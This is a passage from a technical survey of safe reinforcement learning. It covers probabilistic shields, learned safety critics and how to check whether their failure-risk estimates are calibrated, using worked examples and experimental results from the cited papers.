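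Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the difficulty is not limited to this rule. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with random outcomes.) Ideally, a shield would keep the total failure probability below a limit without interfering with any policy that already meets the limit. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment where no shield can do both.

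Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent tries to take the fatal action in the left room, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield can't observe. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only there.

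Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk taken along the observed path and intervenes once that sum exceeds the limit, which can be too late to keep the total risk across all paths within the limit. A pessimistic shield counts every path not taken at its worst-case risk. This keeps the total below the limit, but in their experiments the shield allowed only what a zero-risk shield would allow. They also build shields gradually from logged behavior, adding one permission at a time and keeping it only if the total stays within the limit. In the example, whichever room comes first in the log gets the permission.

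The risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall is another way to solve this problem. The agent has to divide its allowance among the possible outcomes before it acts. With an allowance of 0.5 before the coin toss, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse. This gives the shield the information it was missing and makes both acceptable policies possible.

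Suppose the robot's allowed probability of falling is 0.1 for the whole ledge crossing. A fast first step uses 0.05 of this, and if the robot doesn't fall, it has (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.053, left. Taking the other nine steps slowly would use 0.009, so the shield allows the fast step. A second fast step would leave 0.003, which is less than the 0.008 required for the remaining eight slow steps, so the shield blocks it. The robot's probability of falling during the crossing is therefore at most 0.059.

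### Calculating during the run

Computing the shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took about six hours, because the model checker had to evaluate every relevant situation in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) applies the same δ rule but calculates only for the decisions that the agent is about to face. For example, a robot travelling down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. The shield uses that time to calculate where the other robots might be by then and how risky each exit would be.

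They tried this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in all 200 measured calculations. At 20 steps the worst case took about three seconds, and the time grows exponentially from there. With a look-ahead of 15 steps, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision and won about 96% of its games after training, compared with 54% for an unshielded agent. Online calculation makes larger environments manageable, but it does not make the model more accurate or extend the guarantee beyond the look-ahead.

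### Noisy sensors

All these shields need to know which state the agent is in. If a camera gives a probability of 0.4 that there is fire to the right, a shield that needs a yes or a no has to round this to "no fire". Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probability and use it to adjust how often the agent takes each action:

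new probability of action = old probability × (chance that the action is safe) / (average chance of safety under the old policy)

In one example, a car's sensors give a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose braking is always safe, and the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability. The policy's overall probability of safety is then 0.64, so the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28/0.64, or about 0.22.

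The car still accelerates more than one time in five, even though accelerating carries a 72% risk of a crash. This may be reasonable if a crash does limited damage, but not if a single crash is a catastrophe. Yang and colleagues also penalize unsafe policies during training, which makes such actions rarer but does not rule them out.

They compared their method with a shield that accepts or rejects actions and with an unshielded agent in three simple games. With noisy sensors, their agents committed 51% fewer violations than the unshielded ones and 25% fewer than those with the rejecting shield, and collected slightly more reward. In a car-racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors, because its safety model covered where the grass was but not the car's inertia.

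A shield can instead compute safe actions for the whole set of states the system might be in, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025).

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to shields is that somebody has to supply a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues called this the main downside of their approach and considered it unavoidable. Their shield needs only a list of what can happen, but a probabilistic shield also needs to know how likely each outcome is, and nobody may have that information for a new environment.

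When the slip probabilities are unknown, engineers can estimate them from data, but a small sample can miss a real risk. If fast steps have a true slip rate of 0.05, the engineers have a 36% chance of seeing no slips in 20 fast steps. They would then estimate the slip rate as zero, and a shield built on that estimate would let the robot run the whole way.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. After 20 fast steps without a slip, its 95% confidence interval for the probability of a slip runs from 0 to about 0.17. The shield then calculates risk using the worst value in the range at every step, and allocates a risk allowance on that basis.

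They prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield violates the requirement with probability at most p, where p is the designer's limit. The guarantee concerns the real environment, although nobody knows its probabilities exactly. It depends on several assumptions:

- A finite set of states captures everything relevant to safety.
- The engineers know which outcomes each action can have, or at least the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have.
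- Even in the worst case within the ranges, some policy stays within the limit p. Otherwise there is no shield to build.
- The ranges do contain the true probabilities. This is a matter of confidence, which was set at 95% in the experiments.

A second theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy. Under some further conditions, this loss shrinks as the ranges narrow.

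The experiments used two versions each of three tasks: managing a streaming buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields built on single estimates often exceeded the permitted failure rate, while the robust shields stayed within it. The robust shields earned less reward when samples were few, and in a version of Pac-Man where the agent sometimes slips, they could not be built without more data. With many samples, they performed almost as well as a shield given the true probabilities. Each test covered only three runs of 15 episodes, too few to measure a 5% failure rate precisely, so the main evidence for safety is the theorem.

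The theorem is not enough for an agent that must never fail. Its limit p applies to each episode, and in ordinary Pac-Man p was 0.05. An agent that failed with that probability in every episode would have less than a 1% chance of completing 100 training episodes without a failure. A much smaller p would help, but it would require much narrower ranges and therefore more observations. Even to certify that an all-slow crossing of the ledge fails at most 10% of the time, the engineers would need to observe about 350 slow steps without a slip.

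The other gap is the source of the samples. Sampling requires trying the dangerous actions too, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did in a simulator. Their Pac-Man model has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples per state requires more than 90 million simulated steps for each action. If the simulator has the wrong slip rate, the ranges will narrow around the wrong value, and the proof will hold only for the simulator.

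Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the separate sampling phase by starting with a shield based on almost no data and recomputing it every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience. They still assume that the possible outcomes of each action are known. A cautious shield treats an untested action much like a dangerous one, so it can prevent the agent from ever learning that the action is safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, and accept that some of these steps will end badly.

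The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most environments, the agent had about as many violations during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. In a task that involved flying near a gravity well, the final policy failed in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99% without a shield. But in an aircraft-avoidance task it failed in about 8%, slightly more than the 7.3% without a shield. The agent had found a mediocre route early in training and flown it often. This made the estimates for that route precise and made it look safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it.

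How far ahead the shield looked mattered as much as the estimates. In one environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy failed in 40% of episodes, because the agent had already committed to the dangerous road by the time the shield could detect the danger. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the policy never failed.

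## How does a safety critic learn to predict failure?

A safety critic learns from examples of failure and needs no model of the environment. The main difficulties are deciding what the critic should assume about the agent's later actions and learning from so few failures.

### Intrinsic fear

An early safety critic was a response to a weakness of deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a simple game in which a player walks on a hill, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge. The agent quickly learns to turn back before the edge. But once it stops falling, falls disappear from the recent experience it trains on. The network forgets them, and the agent drifts uphill until it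 falls again. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the network forgets the penalty along with the fall.

Intrinsic fear is a method that adds a second network, used only to detect danger. When the agent dies, the last k states before its death go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The second network trains on batches drawn half from each buffer to predict whether a catastrophe is at most k steps away. The agent then trains on its usual reward minus the predicted danger of the next state multiplied by λ, a weight the designer picks.

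The choice of k matters a lot. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first tried a small k. In the runs that went badly, the network gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved, so they raised k to 20. With intrinsic fear, agents in the hill game stopped dying within 14 runs, and agents in Cart-Pole did far better than ordinary ones. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids the agents scored more and lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest they scored more while losing lives about as often as ordinary agents.

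They also proved a bound on how much the penalty can hurt performance. If the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 40, the value they used in the hill game, the bound still allows a loss of 0.4.

The half-and-half batches distort the danger score, so it can't be read as a probability. Suppose 1% of recorded states came shortly before a catastrophe. Balanced batches then multiply the odds of danger by 99, so a state with a real risk of 5% gets a score of about 0.84. This is harmless in a penalty, because the designer tunes its weight anyway, but a 5% threshold on the score wouldn't correspond to a 5% risk. Intrinsic fear also doesn't block any actions, so the agent has to die several times before the penalty can work.

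### The failure Bellman equation

A classifier with a fixed window treats a catastrophe k steps away as danger and one k + 1 steps away as safety. SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, replaces the window with a recursive rule, the failure Bellman equation. After any action, either the next state is a failure or the agent lands somewhere else and faces the risk from there. Without discounting, this gives

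F(s, a) = P(failure at the next step) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × F(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ that are not failures, and a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. (If the policy chooses at random, F(s′, a′) is an average over its choices.)

If the robot on the ledge always runs, its last step has a risk of 0.05. The risk from the step before it onward is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0975. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives a risk of 0.40 for a fast first step. If the first step is slow and the other nine are fast, the risk is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.37, which is still about 0.37.

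A shield does a similar calculation with known slip probabilities, but the critic is trained only on records, one step at a time. If a recorded step ended in a failure, the training target is 1. Otherwise the target is the critic's current estimate for the following step. Training reduces the squared difference between estimate and target. About one in twenty fast last steps ends in a fall, so the targets for that step average 0.05, and the critic learns the slip rate without anyone having measured it. That estimate then enters the targets for the ninth step, and so on back to the first. The estimates for early steps rise gradually, so the start of the crossing can look safe for some time after the first recorded falls.

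The critic has learned the risk of always running, the policy that the filter is supposed to prevent. Both estimates are correct for that policy, but with a threshold of 0.10 they would make the filter block even the slow step.

### The bias from discounting

In practice, critics multiply the right-hand side of the equation by a discount factor γ below 1, so a failure that is certain to happen in n steps gets an estimate of γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps gets about 0.37, the same estimate as a 37% chance of failing almost immediately.

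A good reason to accept this bias is that, without discounting or a limited horizon, any lasting risk gives every state a failure probability of 1. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that this makes it difficult to compare the safety of different states. Discounting restores the differences by giving more weight to failures that would happen sooner.

Srinivasan and colleagues used a default γ of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.1. Certain failure seven steps away then scores 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and passes the filter. Here are the estimates for the first step of the ledge crossing if the robot runs afterwards:

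| Discount factor | Fast first step | Slow first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.103 | 0.072 |

With γ = 0.7, a threshold of 0.10 allows the slow step and blocks the fast one, which seems to be what the engineers wanted. This is partly luck, because the critic's estimate is based on too much running but discounting removes most of the risk, and the two errors roughly cancel. Later in the crossing they no longer do. With seven steps left, the estimate for a fast step drops just below 0.10, so a robot that runs whenever the threshold allows will run from there to the end. It falls in 30% of crossings, three times the rate one would expect from the threshold.

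Discounting makes a critic too optimistic when it estimates the chance of failure, and too pessimistic when it estimates the chance of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. Estimates made with a fixed discount were too low, and a compensation factor brought them much closer to the true probabilities.

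Another option is to drop the recursion and return to a window. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each recorded state by whether the robot failed within the next H steps and trains the critic to predict the label. It reports that a longer window catches more failures that build up slowly, such as a stumble after a bad foot placement. A longer window also makes the critic harder to train and can make it too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Training gives less weight to examples in which failure came late, so the critic still plays down distant failures.

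### SQRL in practice

SQRL trains in two phases. In the first, the agent practices an easier task where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from them. In the second, the agent learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions and constrains its policy updates.

Srinivasan and colleagues collect the critic's training data with the filter switched on, so that its estimates don't reflect reckless behavior. Suppose that, on the ledge, the critic uses no discounting and has learned the exact risk of a robot that runs whenever the filter allows it. With a threshold of 0.10, the filter then allows running only on the last two steps, and the crossing fails with probability 0.105 instead of 0.40. This is slightly over the threshold because, early in the crossing, even a slow step scores a little above 0.10. When no action is allowed, the filter chooses the one with the lowest estimate.

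Their implementation departs from this idea, however. Early in training, a critic that learned only from filtered behavior rejected most safe actions, and the agent could not improve. So although the filtered agent collects the data, they draw the next action from the unfiltered policy when they compute the training targets.

The experiments covered three simulated environments. In a navigation task, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safe route. In the second environment, a four-legged robot called Minitaur practiced walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. In the third, a robot hand practiced quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it further without dropping it. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with SAC, a standard learning algorithm without a safety critic, and with four earlier safety methods, including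 the risk-sensitive learning of Geibel and Wysotzki. These are the results for learning the harder task:

| Task | Failures with SQRL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | about 1% of episodes | the only method that was safe while learning |
| Minitaur | about 5% of the time | SAC fell about three times as often |
| Cube | fewest drops of all methods | SAC performed the task better but dropped the cube more |

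The critic's practice therefore helped on a related but harder task, although in the cube experiments the filter was too cautious for the larger rotation. In the navigation task, the designer could control how cautious the agent was by changing the threshold. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it went between the lava pits.

A robot that falls 5% of the time has not avoided catastrophe, though, and the theorem behind SQRL does not close the gap. It keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold under four assumptions:

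- The critic's estimates are exactly right for the states and actions it has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The practice data cover everything that the agent will meet in the harder task.
- In every safe state, some action can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption rules out the ledge, where both slip rates, 0.05 and 0.001, are below a threshold of 0.1 and the danger comes from small risks adding up. The first assumption is roughly what one would like the critic to achieve, so the theorem isn't evidence that the critic has achieved it.

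The same equation is still used, now on physical robots. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug while a critic checked each action. If the estimated risk was too high, or the critic had too little evidence to judge, a second policy, trained beforehand on human demonstrations of recovery, took over and moved the arm to a safer position. Across this task and two simulated ones, their method had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier method that also switches to a recovery policy. They do not claim that it guarantees zero violations.

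### Conservative safety critics

SQRL relies on a practice phase in which the agent can fail freely. Bharadhwaj and colleagues wanted to reduce failures from the start of training, when the critic has seen little and its errors are large. They therefore push its estimates upwards. To the usual squared error they add the term

α × (average estimate for actions in the records − average estimate for actions the current policy would choose)

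Training makes the total as small as possible, so it lowers the first average and raises the second. If the critic stored a separate number for every state and action, each update would produce

estimate = target + α × (policy's share of the action / records' share of the action − 1)

Suppose 20% of the recorded first steps on the ledge are fast and 80% are slow, but the current policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.05, the lowest value tested, the estimate for a fast step rises from 0.40 to about 0.48, and the estimate for a slow step falls from 0.37 to about 0.35. The term raises the average estimate over the actions that the policy now prefers, with the largest increases for actions the agent has rarely tried, but it does not make every estimate conservative. If the policy chooses actions in exactly the same proportions as the records, the term has no effect.

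The filter's threshold also changes during training. For each round it is

(1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round)

where χ is the designer's limit on failures per episode. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05, an action must have an estimate below 0.0005 to pass, even after a round without any failures. If the previous round exceeded the limit, the threshold is negative and nothing passes. The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimate among its 100 attempts, so in such rounds the critic's ranking of actions matters more than its numbers.

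Finally, a constraint keeps each new policy close to the last one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use these ingredients to prove a bound that holds with high probability after every policy update:

P(failure in an episode) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × c/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the error from measuring the previous failure rate on a limited sample, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the risk. δ limits how far the policy may move in one update. c is the largest change in risk, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old one.

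The bound is too weak to give a usable limit on failures. With the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × c. According to the paper, the only value of c that can be guaranteed in advance is 2, which makes the term about 2,800, while any probability is at most 1. In principle a large Δ could cancel the term, but Δ would have to be about 28, and the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1. For the term to add no more than 0.05, c would have to be below about 0.00004. The formula does explain why small policy updates and overstated risk help. The proof also assumes that each update solves the constrained problem, which errors in the neural network can prevent.

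Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks:

- steering a point-shaped agent around traps
- steering a car around traps
- pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it
- pushing a block without leaving a marked area
- walking with a four-legged robot without falling

They compared their method with four others: an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimization (an established method for limiting expected cost), and a safety critic made of 20 networks. Over four runs per method, their agents had up to 50% fewer failures than the earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. They published the failure counts as curves, so the percentage is the clearest summary available.

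Even with χ set to zero, there were "quite a few failures" early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the untrained critic. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, failures fell considerably when the researchers gave the agents 1,000 labeled examples of safe and unsafe states before training, which suggests a partial remedy. An agent whose first failure would be a catastrophe would need such data, and probably far more than 1,000 examples.

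### Caution only where the critic is uncertain

The main objection to conservative critics is that they can stop the agent from learning. An agent that chooses among continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel, improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which is how much the estimated risk changes when the action changes slightly. If the critic rates nearly every action as dangerous, the slope is close to zero and the agent can't tell which way is safer. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that uniform caution has this effect, particularly when training also penalizes estimated risk heavily.

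Their uncertain safety critic applies the upward pressure selectively. For each recorded step, they calculate how much training on that step would change the critic's parameters. A large value means the critic has little other evidence about such steps. They weight the conservative term by the logarithm of one plus this value, and double the weight if the predicted cost is above average. They then create artificial targets for the most uncertain steps by interpolating between the nearest steps where the critic is confident.

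They tested the critic on six simulated tasks. Cost here is the total of safety violations in an episode, so the critics predict an expected total and not a probability. The table gives the average cost, with the average reward in brackets:

| Task | Cost limit | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
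| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative one on five tasks and a higher reward on four. This partly supports the objection, although the differences in cost are small compared with the spread of the results. Bethell and colleagues also claim that their critic reduces violations by about 40%. That figure matches the comparison on CarButton1 with an agent that has no safety constraint. The conservative critic had the lowest cost of the three on that task. The new critic's average cost was still over the limit on four of the six tasks.

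The evidence about the slope is stronger. On CarGoal2, the squared error in the slope of each critic's map of danger, compared with the true map, was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the standard one and 1.95 for the conservative one. The conservative critic was the best at separating safe from unsafe areas overall, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new critic, but its map was a poor guide to which small change would reduce the danger. That may help explain why its average cost was higher than the standard critic's on four of the six tasks, though only marginally on CarGoal1.

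Too little caution is also a problem. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies underestimated cost as a key reason why agents violate their constraints during training. Its method stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent gets close to them again. In the paper's experiments, this significantly reduced violations and kept performance comparable to that of other methods. The two findings are compatible, because a critic can overstate the risk in one region and understate it in another, but they are evidence against applying the same correction everywhere.

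### Too few failures to learn from

As a safety critic helps an agent avoid failures, it has fewer failures to learn from. A robot that always walks slowly along the ledge falls about ten times in 1,000 crossings, or once in every 1,000 steps. If the critic trains on random batches of 256 steps, about three batches in four contain no fall. A critic that rated every step as perfectly safe would be right about 99% of the crossings, so ordinary training gives it only a weak signal to improve.

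The training data also change as the policy improves. Ju and colleagues describe a drift towards safe examples that continues until the critic forgets failures it used to recognize. Lipton and colleagues found the same forgetting in 2016, but here it affects the component meant to prevent it. The remedy is similar to the earlier one. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each, so that old failures stay in the training data.

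They expect a fixed share of failures in each training batch to reduce misses and help keep the critic calibrated. But if that share is higher than the real failure rate, the critic's estimates will be too high, as happened with the half-and-half batches used for intrinsic fear. Engineers may be able to correct the estimates afterwards by recalibrating the critic against observed failure rates. A more serious limit is that replaying ten falls a thousand times still provides only ten examples of how the robot can fall. More variety has to come from simulation, from near misses, or from people who label dangerous actions before the agent takes them, which takes a lot of their time.

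## Which estimates match the true failure rate?

A filter that blocks every action with an estimated risk above 5% limits the real risk only if its estimates are right. Engineers can check the estimates by collecting many actions rated near 5% and counting how many end in catastrophe. A single action isn't enough, because it either ends in catastrophe or doesn't.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a safety critic rates 1,000 actions in a simulator, and the agent then takes all of them:

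| Estimated risk | Actions | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed failure rate of each group against its estimate. If the estimates take many different values, engineers first sort them into bins and use the average of each bin. For a perfectly calibrated critic, all points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie above it, because the critic understates the risk, and the third lies below it. A filter with a threshold of 0.15 would allow the whole middle group, although one in five of those actions fails.

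The expected calibration error is the average gap between estimate and observed rate, weighted by the size of each group. In this example it is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.044.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a safe result as 0. A failure with an estimate of 0.10 contributes 0.81, and a safe action with the same estimate contributes 0.01. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, explain that the score is the sum of two parts:

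Brier score = average of (estimate − r)² + average of r × (1 − r)

where r is the observed failure rate among actions with the same estimate. The first part measures calibration. The second is small if each group almost always fails or almost never does, so it measures how well the estimates separate dangerous actions from safe ones. The critic's score is 0.003 + 0.074, or about 0.077.

Here is how the critic compares with three alternatives on the same 1,000 actions:

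| Estimates | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's own | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| The observed rate of each group | 0 | 0.074 |
| 0.09 for every action | 0 | 0.082 |
| The critic's own, divided by 10 | 0.084 | 0.087 |

The third row is perfectly calibrated, since 9% of all actions fail. But a filter can't use it, because any threshold would block either every action or none.

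When failures are rare, a critic can score well on both measures without predicting any of them. The robot that always walks slowly falls in 1% of crossings, so a critic that rated every crossing as perfectly safe would score 0.01 on both.

### Ranking without calibration

Researchers often report how well an estimate ranks risks instead, commonly using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dividing every estimate by 10 doesn't change the order, so the AUC stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.15 the filter would then allow all 1,000 actions.

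*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* argues that for collision warnings a ranking is enough, and that driving data can't support much more. Learning the probability of a collision would require a reliable risk label for every moment of driving, and collisions are too rare to provide one. It is easier to judge which of two moments is more dangerous. For example, a moment just before a crash is more dangerous than one several seconds earlier. The method learns a score R from such pairs with the formula

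P(a is more dangerous than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change any comparison. Such scores are enough for a warning system, because its designers can adjust the threshold until drivers get a tolerable number of alarms. But a filter that has to keep the failure probability below a stated limit needs the probability itself.

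### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a model's errors without assuming that the model is accurate. Engineers keep some cases out of training, record the model's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest error. The error on the next case will stay within this bound with probability at least 0.95.

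The proof is a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of errors, and 95 of those places are within the bound. This condition, called exchangeability, means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint probability. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, no finite bound can guarantee 95% coverage.

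Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) note in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage is between about 0.91 and 0.98 nine times out of ten. The guarantee also averages over states. If a tenth of the states were near danger, a bound that covered only half of the errors there and every error elsewhere would still have 95% coverage.

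A safety filter's interventions can break exchangeability. Tabbara and colleagues faced this problem with a neural network that approximates Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The network estimates how much safety margin a backup policy could preserve from a given state, and the filter switches to that policy when the margin reaches zero. To correct for optimistic estimates, Tabbara and colleagues took one state from each of many recorded runs and simulated the backup policy from there. They measured how far each estimate exceeded the margin the policy achieved, and subtracted a conformal bound on this error from all later estimates.

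But the corrected filter switches earlier than the one that produced the recorded runs, so the system reaches different states. They acknowledge that this may violate the exchangeability assumption. To address this, they add a second conformal step, running the finished filter on new starting states and calibrating on complete runs.

### Hand-designed estimates

Researchers can measure the calibration of a score such as time-to-collision only after converting it into a probability, usually with extreme value theory. They can then compare the predicted number of crashes with accident records.

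In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) predicted yearly crashes at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023. They based the predictions on near misses in simulated traffic. They simulated an hour of morning rush-hour traffic at each intersection five times, using two kinds of simulated driver. One kind followed standard hand-written rules, and the other was a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic in 19 countries.

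Predictions based on the learned drivers' near misses were close to the records. The same calculation gave no meaningful predictions with the rule-based drivers, presumably because nobody had tuned their rules to these intersections. The accuracy of an estimate based on near misses therefore depends on how realistically the drivers behave. Directly counting the learned drivers' occasional crashes gave poor predictions.

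The agreement is encouraging, but accident records are a weak test. Under Liu and colleagues' uncertainty formula, three crashes in three years are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so two predictions that differ tenfold could both fit. The test also checks only yearly totals, while a filter needs the right probability for a single encounter.

De Gelder and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true risk of a single encounter, which makes it very hard to compare two measures objectively. They could only check whether their own crash probabilities followed the expected trends, and found that they did. Counts of near misses don't settle the question either, because Li and colleagues report that the correlation between near-miss and crash counts varies with the context, the threshold and the study design.

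Learned measures of conflict have had mixed results against the hand-designed ones. In an early comparison, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, trained a model on lane changes on German highways. It learns how much distance drivers normally keep in each situation and treats unusually small distances as conflicts. They tested it on 66 near-crashes from an American study. The first three seconds of each recording counted as safe, and the three seconds before the vehicles came closest counted as dangerous. These are the results, with the best threshold for each measure:

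| Measure | Near-crashes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | 63 of 66 | 3 |
| Time-to-collision (below 4.2 s) | 62 of 66 | 0 |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 61 of 66 | 5 |
| Distance as a share of stopping distance | 38 of 66 | 17 |

The learned measure caught one more near-crash than time-to-collision but raised three more false alarms. Jiao and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same 66 events, so all four measures would probably do worse on new data. Most of the events were rear-end conflicts, for which time-to-collision works best.

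On lane changes, the two measures disagreed much more. Of the 750 conflicts that at least one measure flagged, both flagged 67, time-to-collision alone flagged 18, and the learned measure alone flagged 665. Without crash records for these encounters, nobody can tell how many of the 665 were false alarms. The ordinal method of 2026 has since produced earlier and more precise warnings than existing measures on two sets of American driving data. Both studies tested detection or ranking, so they provide no evidence about calibration.

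### Shields

A shield calculates the exact probability of failure in its model, so how well its estimate matches the real failure rate depends on whether the model is right. On a wet ledge, a fast step slips 10% of the time instead of the 5% in the model. The shield still calculates a 5.9% risk for one fast step followed by nine slow ones, but the robot falls in about 10.8% of crossings. Repeating the calculation or simulating the model would not reveal the error.

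A shield's figure may also be an upper limit rather than a prediction. The right test of a limit is whether the real failure rate stays below it, as it did for the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

An accurate model of normal conditions may not help when conditions change. Kushwaha and Biron provide related evidence from a barrier filter, which depends on a model in much the same way. They replaced its learned model of a simulated quadrotor with the benchmark's physical model, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. When they made the quadrotor 5% heavier than the model assumed, the quadrotor still fell below its minimum altitude in every episode. Part of the reason was that thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of that margin.

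### Predicting safety from camera images

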